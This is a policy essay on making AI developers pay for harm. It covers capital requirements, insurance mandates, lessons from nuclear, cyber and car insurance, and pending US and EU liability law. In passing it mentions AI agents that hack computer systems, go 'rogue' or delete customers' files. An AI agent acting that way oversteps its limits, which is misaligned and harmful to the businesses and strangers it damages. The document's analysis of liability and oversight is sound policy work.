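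In the earlier example of this kind, the chance of an accident is fixed at 1%, and spending 9 on care reduces the harm from 10,000 to 1,000. A firm takes no care until it has assets of 1,900. Suppose the government set the minimum capital requirement at 1,000, the harm a careful firm would cause in an accident. Firms with assets between 1,000 and 1,900 would be allowed to operate, but they would take no care and would cause harm of 10,000 in an accident.

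Lowering the requirement slightly is no longer almost costless, because a firm just above 1,900 costs society 19 and a firm just below it costs 100. Kim and Koh prove that the best policy may be to ban every firm below the threshold. In this example, the ban is best if projects worth more than 19 are worth less than 100 on average. This could matter for AI precautions such as monitoring agents and shutting them down quickly, which often limit the damage from a failure without preventing the failure.

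Kim and Koh also find that the requirement should be at least as high when firms may meet it with insurance as when they may not, because insurance lets poorer firms comply. With a requirement of 1,900, the firm with 400 would buy cover of about 1,515 for a premium of about 15. In their model, it would then take full care even if nobody checked.

That last result relies on an unusual kind of insurance. The insurer pays a fixed sum after any accident, and the firm keeps what is left after compensating its victims, so it profits from keeping the damage small. Ordinary liability insurance pays only the damages the firm owes. With that coverage, the firm with 400 would spend more on limiting the damage than it would save, so it would take no care unless the insurer insisted. Trout reads the literature as suggesting that capital rules may suit accidents whose likelihood a firm controls, while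 insurance may suit accidents whose size it controls. The case for insurance in those accidents is weak unless insurers can see what firms do.

### Firms that are short of cash

Evans and Gilpatric would prefer minimum capital rules to compulsory insurance for industries in financial distress, even if insurers could see exactly how careful each firm was. They argue that insurance doesn't solve a shortage of money, because it delays the cost of accidents.

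Trout disagrees. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a professional interest in the question, though the company did not fund the research. Trout's main objection is that a capital rule can add to a firm's financial distress. A firm with assets of 2,600 could normally lose all of it before having to close. If the law requires it to hold 2,500, it has to close once it loses more than 100, so every dollar it spends on care threatens its survival more. In Trout's view, Evans and Gilpatric treat money that a firm is required to hold as if the firm were free to spend it.

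Trout also denies that insurance simply delays costs, since a firm pays premiums every year, including years without accidents. These early payments could change the behaviour of a firm worried about running out of cash. If the insurer can observe care, a firm in the original example that raises its spending on care from 1 to 9 will cut its premium from 50 to 10. It spends 8 more and saves 40, so the precaution helps it survive. Without insurance, the same precaution uses up cash and pays off only if it prevents an accident.

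Finally, Trout points out that the insurers in Evans and Gilpatric's model can only set premiums. Real insurers can also inspect firms, require precautions, pay for safety research and refuse to insure firms that look too dangerous. How often they do so, and whether they could do it well for AI, are separate questions.

Trout's objection to capital rules is strong when firms can't raise more money, but it also applies to compulsory insurance. A firm that must have insurance to operate will close if its insurer cancels the policy, and distressed firms are the most likely to struggle with the premium. A capital rule would do less damage if firms could draw on the required capital in a bad year and rebuild it later, although victims could collect less until then. Where owners can put in new money, as in Pitchford's model, the rule relieves the shortage that worries Evans and Gilpatric.

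Trout argues that holding more assets doesn't change the advantage a developer gets from beating its rivals, whereas an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race.

### What keeping firms out costs

A fixed capital requirement favours large companies. Alphabet and Anthropic could easily meet a requirement of $20 billion, but Mistral could not. In Shavell's 2002 model, the firms that can meet the requirement also charge higher prices, because they have fewer competitors.

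An insurance mandate can have the same effect if it lets companies insure themselves. Trout expects the largest developers to use captives, which are insurers owned by the firms they cover, while smaller developers have to rely on whatever outside insurers will sell them. Trout would therefore ban captives and require frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Even at an annual premium of 6%, that would cost $120 million a year, four times Mistral's yearly revenue in 2025. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, could charge less because it returns any surplus to them.

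Fewer competitors might make AI safer, according to models by Atkeson and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues. But the firms excluded by minimum capital rules may offer something nobody else does. Munch and Smallwood found that out-of-state insurers did not replace the local ones that capital rules eliminated, probably because the small firms had sold specialised policies to groups of customers they knew well. Some American doctors and hospitals set up their own insurers offshore, partly to avoid the rules.

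Liability can also stop new products from appearing. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied medical implants after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients whose implants had failed could get little from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants brought these suppliers little revenue, and many stopped selling to any implant maker. In a January 1993 letter to its customers, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them.

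Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. In the 2019 version of their study, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could get materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the decline. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

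The implant study shows how much an industry can lose when it depends on a few large suppliers and they decide that its legal risks are not worth the revenue. Under an insurance mandate, AI developers would depend on insurers in the same way. If insurers refused to cover them, even careful developers would have to stop work. The study doesn't measure how a capital rule or an insurance mandate would affect AI, because implant makers were subject to neither.

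The case also supports making small firms more able to pay. Patients sued DuPont because Vitek had no money. If implant makers had carried enough insurance to compensate their patients, suppliers might have had less reason to leave the market. Galasso and Luo think AI and robotics could face the same problem, since many innovators in those fields are small firms that an accident could bankrupt.

Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s tended to spend more on research, perhaps because they were looking for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that lawsuits reduced launches of new medical devices, but it found no slowdown in the firms' patenting and some evidence that they developed safer devices. Ordinary lawsuits seem to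 change what firms work on, while losing an essential supplier can stop the work.

### Basing the requirement on the model

Exempting small or young firms would protect newcomers, but it would remove the rule where it is most needed, because small firms are the most likely to be judgment-proof. It would also give large companies a reason to hand dangerous work to exempt firms, as Allied Chemical did with its pesticide.

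A better approach is to base the requirement on how much harm a model could do. The table gives the best capital requirement for accidents of different sizes, in millions of dollars. It uses the earlier example, in which care makes accidents less likely and projects are worth anything from 0 to 79.

| Harm from an accident | Best capital requirement |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | None |
| 5,000 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 625 |
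| 20,000 | 2,500 |

In this range, doubling the harm quadruples the best capital requirement. The firm with 400 could sell a model that could cause the two smaller accidents without raising any money, but it would need more capital before releasing a more dangerous one. A company that made only transcription software would probably need no additional capital, however young or poor it was. A rich company could not avoid the requirement by putting a dangerous model in a small subsidiary.

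Trout's proposal goes some way towards this by covering only developers at the frontier, perhaps in proportion to how much frontier development they do. But the frontier is defined relative to the leading developers. A developer a few months behind them could release a model as dangerous as one whose maker had to buy $2 billion of insurance, yet be exempt because the leaders had since advanced. A fixed capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without help, would cover both developers.

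Someone would have to measure that ability before the model's release. A developer that might need another $2 billion if its model passed a hacking test would have a strong incentive to skip the test or run it badly. The government could remove that incentive by having outsiders do the testing, or by assuming that any model trained with a large amount of computing power is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

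## Whether insurers make firms safer

In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance works best when insurers can see how careful each firm is. Real insurers have to pay to find this out, then charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Some have done this well enough to influence a whole industry, while others have covered a risk for twenty years and learned little about how to reduce it.

### What insurers can do

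Once an insurer has sold a policy, it profits from any accident it can cheaply prevent. Suppose it charges a developer $10 million for a year's cover and expects to pay $8 million in claims. If it spends $500,000 on an inspection that prevents $2 million of claims, its profit rises from $2 million to $3.5 million. Trout describes several ways for an insurer to influence its customers:

- It can charge careful firms lower premiums.
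- It can make a firm pay the first part of any loss.
- It can require certain precautions before it sells a policy, or refuse to sell one.
- It can inspect a firm or monitor it continuously.
- It can refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke the policy's terms.
- It can pay for safety research and share the results with its customers.
- It can lobby the government to make a precaution compulsory.

Most of the ways insurers can make firms safer cost money, and competition can make them unprofitable. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. Insurers also put less effort into small policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

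An insurer can also reduce claims without making anyone safer, by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research on employment discrimination insurance that found insurers mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits, not on treating workers better. He considers this the worst way for insurance to fail. Strict liability makes this approach less tempting because victims don't have to prove carelessness, so lawyers have less to argue about.

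### Cars and storage tanks

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers set up in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. The institute developed crash ratings for cars and lobbied for airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but better roads, medicine and traffic laws also contributed, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

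The evidence on monitoring is clearer. Some American insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting the insurer record how they drive. Trout cites a 2021 study by Jin and Vasserman, which found that safer drivers were more likely to accept, and that those who accepted then became 30% safer. Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence that having insurance makes drivers less careful. The two findings are compatible because carelessness costs a driver more when the insurer is monitoring them.

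The evidence on pollution also varies with the type of risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent pollution or made firms more careless. This fits the idea that insurers work hardest to prevent losses where a single claim could be large. The Texas bond rule suggests that insurers can also discipline small firms, at least when a public record of violations makes those firms easy to check.

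### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants at first because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which clarified who was liable for an accident, required plant operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond it. Insurers then pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers. Today, an operator's own insurance pays first. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the industry has to contribute, so each has a financial stake in the others' safety.

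American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those that score badly. Trout reports that the insurer's scores correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the usually private ratings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The insurer therefore seems able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums normally include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have come closer partly because they were cautious.

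Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. Their share is hard to determine because the regulator and the industry's own institute were pressing the same plants to improve. Insurers also had unusually favourable conditions. There were only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites, and no rival insurer could win customers by inspecting less.

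### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches and attacks on computers. It spread in the United States after California passed the first law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, in 2002, and the people affected began to sue. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to discuss how to help the market grow. The department expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to give discounts to companies that adopted them, and to do so much faster than the government could write regulations.

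Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security.

Insurers lacked good data on cyberattacks. Companies didn't have to report most kinds of attack and had good reason to hide them. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims didn't predict future ones well. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

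Insurers also struggled to judge how careful a company was. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly, or that it required a second proof of identity at login even if it had overlooked some old accounts. Customers and brokers resisted anything more intrusive, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business to competitors. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. These premiums were accurate enough to keep insurers solvent, but a company that improved its security usually paid the same amount.

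Even paying claims taught insurers little about which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. Those lawyers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record. This limited the customer's liability, but the insurer lost information that could have helped prevent the next attack.

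One fault in Windows or in Amazon's cloud service could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Schwarcz and Wolff base this argument mainly on how cyber insurers work rather than on comparing insured and uninsured companies. Their evidence is strong that insurers had few ways to improve security, but it doesn't measure how much security improved.

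### Why AI could be harder to insure

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be at least as difficult for insurers. Companies can keep most AI failures quiet, and if a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Checking an AI system takes experts whom most insurers don't employ. The technology changes so quickly that data from past claims soon stops being useful.

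Insurers know even less about which precautions to demand. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's finding that standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally runs a company that sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in showing that they need something new. But if the figure is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cybersecurity requirements.

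Like cloud computing, AI is also concentrated among a few suppliers, so one faulty model could affect many policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and could become frequent enough for insurers to predict. For most other AI risks, they want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of relying on insurers. They note that Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's law on data breaches.

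### Trout's reply

Trout replies that insurers could do much more for AI safety if governments designed the market well. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate.

He argues that cyber insurers have started to solve their information problem. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some precautions to require, including a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' caution with making that second check standard. Cyber insurers took about two decades to get this far, and their record suggests that insurers can spread a precaution once they know it works, but not that they can discover which precautions work.

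Trout adds that cyber insurers have priced the overall risk well. In 2017, despite two worldwide cyberattacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept this figure, since they agree that crude pricing keeps insurers solvent, but they doubt that such pricing makes customers more careful.

Trout answers that crude pricing can still reduce harm by limiting how much of a risky activity firms do. The product in the earlier example costs 10 to make, and care adds 2 but cuts the expected harm to strangers from 9 to 3. A firm with no money would sell the careless version for 10. If the law makes it buy insurance and the insurer can see only how many units it sells, the fair premium is 9 per unit. The firm still takes no care, but it has to charge 19, so it sells fewer units and does less harm.

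The gain is incomplete because a customer who values the product at 16 won't buy it at 19, though a careful firm could serve that customer at a total cost of 15. For that to happen, the insurer has to check that the firm has taken the precaution and cut the premium to 3.

Trout also thinks AI has one advantage over nuclear power, which is that an insurer can cheaply attack a model to see how it fails. The insurer would still need skilled testers and access to the model, and developers could resist both unless the law required them to cooperate.

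### Two designs for a mandate

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to achieve little with one that he recommends.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes that harm third parties |
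| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover them, including failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a company's own captive | Financially strong outside insurers only |

Under the first design, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers. They would make some effort to assess risk, but mostly sell cheap policies and adjust prices as claims came in. The largest companies' captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover) would not challenge their owners' decisions. Where the law allowed, insurers would exclude catastrophes from coverage, though these are the harms developers have the weakest incentives to prevent.

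Under the second design, a single claim might ruin the insurer, so before any claim arrived it would have to study how a disaster could happen and make its customers guard against it. Trout would prefer this insurer to be a mutual owned by the developers. If they failed to set one up, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, as nuclear insurers do.

A mutual could pay for safety work that no developer would pay for alone. Suppose a research project costs $20 million and would cut expected damages by $6 million at each of five developers. None would fund it for its own benefit, but a mutual that insured all five would save $30 million in expected claims. Trout reports that most of the best examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. In earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, Schwarcz also accepted that insurers specialising in one industry can be good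 at preventing losses.

Lower premiums alone probably wouldn't persuade a leading developer to be safer. Trout estimates that premiums would be 6% to 10% of the amount covered. Even if the safest developer paid the lowest rate and the most dangerous paid the highest, the difference on $2 billion of cover would be $80 million a year. OpenAI took in more than that on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a release by a month for testing cost OpenAI 3% of that month's revenue, the loss would cancel out the discount.

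The insurer would have much more influence if it could refuse cover, since a developer without insurance would have to stop work. But a government scheme meant to make cover available may find it hard to turn anyone away. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but does not let them boycott a company, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need published safety standards that its members agreed on.

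The members of a mutual would also be racing one another. The mutual gives each of them a reason to stop the others from being reckless, since they would all pay for an accident. But they might instead agree to keep safety standards low. Trout warns that this is a particular danger under negligence, because courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. If every developer does little testing, a developer that does the same may owe nothing, in which case the mutual won't have to pay.

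### What AI companies can buy in late 2026

Most general business policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue about coverage after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, finds that insurers have mostly not charged for the AI agent risks their policies may cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in such policies. Rosanes also reports that critics point to AIUC's commercial interest in the warning.

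Insurers are now starting to exclude AI explicitly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to do this. Regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because a lawyer mentioned AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked whether theirs have them.

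The largest developers can't buy enough insurance for the lawsuits they already face. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is 15% of the $2 billion that Trout would require. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

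A lack of insurance doesn't necessarily make a rich developer less safe, because the developer pays for its own accidents and so has a reason to prevent them. CSIS worries more about the companies that use AI, which may stop using it if they can't insure against its mistakes. A lack of insurance is a greater safety problem at a developer with few assets. The people it harms may get little compensation, and no insurer checks its precautions.

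Young AI companies can buy some cover. Armilla AI, a specialist, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Trout puts annual premiums for ordinary technology liability policies at 0.3–3% of the amount covered. At those rates, $50 million of cover would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year, though AI cover may cost more. With a $50 million policy, a start-up with $10 million in assets could pay victims up to $60 million instead of $10 million.

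Trout and colleagues explain that start-ups buy insurance voluntarily because large business customers often won't sign a contract with an uninsured supplier. The insurer, in turn, won't cover a start-up until it adopts certain safeguards. AIUC requires companies to meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. Quarterly tests should reveal more than a yearly questionnaire. But AIUC profits from selling policies, so it has a reason not to make its standard too demanding, and it is too early to tell whether certified agents cause fewer accidents.

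This voluntary market also mainly protects business customers. It gives start-ups less reason to prevent harm to strangers, and this is where mandatory insurance could help most.

Other insurers are trying to monitor their customers more closely. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing cover from records of an agent's past actions. Both ideas resemble the way car insurers monitor drivers. They suit frequent mistakes better than rare disasters, because an agent can behave well for a year and still be capable of serious harm.

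### What CSIS proposes

CSIS judges AI against nine criteria that insurers have applied to new risks since the 1980s, and AI fails three outright. One is the size of the largest possible loss, since a fault in one model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Another is the gap between what a customer knows about its own AI systems and what its insurer can find out, which CSIS considers the most basic problem.

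CSIS recommends four steps:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should run a database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and compulsory reports of severe cases.
- State and federal officials should agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and make insurers say clearly whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress should prepare a scheme for catastrophic losses on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, in which developers and the whole industry pay before the government does.
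- Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards.

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of these licensed checkers, sponsored the CSIS study. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of risky bonds could shop around for a favourable rating. CSIS replies that licensing rules could bar checkers from owning shares in the companies they check. That would deal with one conflict, but checkers would still want repeat business. Having the government or an insurer choose the checker would deal with both.

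The database has the widest support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff. It could help insurers price common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would help less with catastrophes that have never happened, although reports of near misses, like the break-ins of summer 2026, could show how a catastrophe might start.

CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and specialist cover is growing. They may be right about ordinary accidents, but the small policies on sale today are little evidence of whether insurers will cover a disaster.

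### What a mandate would do now

The effect of an insurance mandate today would depend mostly on how much cover it required. No insurer is known to offer a developer $2 billion of cover for AI risks, so if a mandate required that much, even Anthropic and OpenAI would have to stop work until the industry or the government created a new insurer. The leaders could then afford the premiums, but a young follower with little revenue might not be able to.

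A requirement to carry $25–50 million of insurance would let most funded start-ups stay in business. Trout expects a low coverage requirement to do little good, but he is thinking mainly of catastrophes at rich frontier developers. If a start-up has few assets and its AI agent might do a few million dollars of damage, even a modest policy would help victims get paid. Inexperienced staff could also learn from an insurer's tests about failures they hadn't expected.

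A small mandate might lead firms to comply only on paper. Start-ups would look for the cheapest policy, and insurers could compete by asking fewer questions, as cyber insurers did. A law could limit this by requiring outsiders to test every insured system and report the results to the government. It could also make insurers cover harm to strangers, which they might otherwise exclude.

An insurance mandate of either size also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for an accident, the developer's liability insurer has no claim to pay and no reason to prevent the accident.

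For now, mandatory insurance is more likely to shut young developers out of the market, or sell them policies that only satisfy the rule, than to make them much more careful. Governments could make it more effective by first requiring incident reports and independent tests, then setting the minimum coverage at amounts insurers already sell. They could raise the minimum for the most dangerous models once an insurer had shown that it could assess their risks and was willing to refuse coverage for the worst.

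## Developer liability: current law, pending bills and rules that reach past the firm's assets

Capital rules and insurance mandates work only if a court would make the developer pay for the harm its models do. In the United States that is often unclear, and even a liable developer can't pay more than it has. The proposals in Congress mostly address the legal uncertainty. Proposals to address developers' lack of assets come mainly from academics, and would collect money from the developer's rivals, investors or partners, or from the developer itself before a disaster happens.

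### What a developer owes today

No federal statute sets out what an AI developer owes the people its models harm, so American victims mostly rely on state law. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. In a product liability case, the victim must show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. Many states require proof that a safer design was available, which is similar to proving carelessness.

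Whether an AI system counts as a product is not settled. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot that she said had contributed to her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let her product liability claim go ahead because the app could be a product and her complaint was about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The law is even less clear when an agent harms strangers. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful a developer has to be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility can be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. American courts are generally reluctant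 to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may be the only losses a break-in causes.

The main federal hacking law doesn't fill the gap, because it requires proof of intent. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

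The Trump administration still prefers existing liability law to new rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for developers to be "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, the White House's AI task force ordered developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they didn't. The task force has since added something closer to a safety rule, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

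The European Union has gone further, at least for individuals. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it doesn't help a company whose computers an AI agent breaks into. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for such a law.

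### What the bills would change

None of the main American proposals on AI liability had become law by early December 2026. They differ on whether a developer that took reasonable care would still have to pay.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Would reasonable care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers and, in some cases, businesses that use their systems | Against some claims |
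| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Yes |
| CLAIM Act, discussion draft (2026) | Developers of agents | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (2026) | Developers whose models do unintended things to third parties | Probably not |

The AI LEAD Act would turn familiar product liability rules into federal law. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The blog objects that the bill's findings rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found a company liable.

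Under one clause of the bill, a business that deploys an AI system could ask to be dropped from a lawsuit only if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A hospital choosing between two AI systems would therefore have a reason to check whether each developer could pay damages.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after a hearing on rogue agents in September 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes its terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Murphy said executives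 could go to prison.

The threat of prison could deter executives even when their firm has too little money to pay damages. But prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the firm's precautions were unreasonable, when nobody has long experience of what reasonable precautions for an AI agent look like. They would probably bring few cases, and a founder who thinks the chance of prosecution is tiny may ignore it. The bill's prospects are also uncertain, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

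Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make it easier for third parties to sue. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable to third parties, in combination with government safety standards and testing. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

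### Strict liability for a firm with few assets

The CLAIM Act would amount to strict liability for agents, which may do little to change how a developer with few assets behaves. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the firm with $400 million in assets spent $1 million on care under both negligence and strict liability, and a firm with $3.6 billion could spend less under strict liability.

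Those results assume that courts can recognise carelessness. Suppose victims can prove a firm's carelessness in only one case in ten, because they can't obtain its test results or understand its code. Under negligence, a firm with $10 billion would expect to pay $1 billion per accident on average, so it would spend about $2.2 million on care. Under strict liability it would spend the full $9 million. A firm with $400 million would spend nothing under negligence and $1 million under strict liability. So where carelessness is hard to prove, strict liability can make a poor firm somewhat more careful, but still not nearly careful enough.

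Negligence also has advantages. A developer that invents something useful usually captures only part of the benefit, so if it has to pay for all of the harm, it may abandon projects that are worth having. In a negligence case, the court also has to examine what the developer did, and other developers can learn from that what to do. But negligence gives developers an extra reason to avoid tests that could become evidence against them. The outside checks that Ramakrishnan proposes would partly fix this problem, and would also suit start-ups whose staff don't know what to look for.

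Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, objects that wider liability leads to expensive litigation and discourages innovation. Legal costs are a real drawback, but evidence from medical devices on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. Ball doesn't oppose all liability, however. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft law that would "clarify and reinforce the common law", the judge-made rules that include negligence. It also includes a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

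Another way to limit litigation is to give developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and publish more about their models. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the carrot. The offer would appeal mostly to firms with large assets. If immunity required $9 million of care in the example, accepting would cut total cost from $19 million to $9 million for a firm with $10 billion. The firm with $400 million would refuse, because liability costs it only $3 million.

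Some developers might also respond to tougher liability by moving abroad. This wouldn't achieve much if the law applied to any developer whose AI agents did harm in the country, since a French or Chinese company would then face the same claims as an American one. But a victim who wins an American judgment against a company whose assets are all in China may never be paid. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States, which would give victims someone to serve with a lawsuit but not necessarily any money. The European directive goes further by letting victims claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, but a model that people download for free may have no importer.

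### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe, because no court can collect after a large enough one. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the risk the developer took. The developer would pay these on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

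Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind that does $5 million. The expected harm is about $100 million, almost all of it from the disaster. A developer with $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the disaster costs it only $2 million on average, and it will ignore the other $98 million. If the court adds $9.8 billion to the damages for each small accident, the developer's expected payments rise by $98 million and equal the expected harm.

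| | Developer with $20 billion | Start-up with $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the release | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected payments under ordinary liability | $2.05 million | $0.09 million |
| Expected payments with near-miss damages | $100 million | $4 million |

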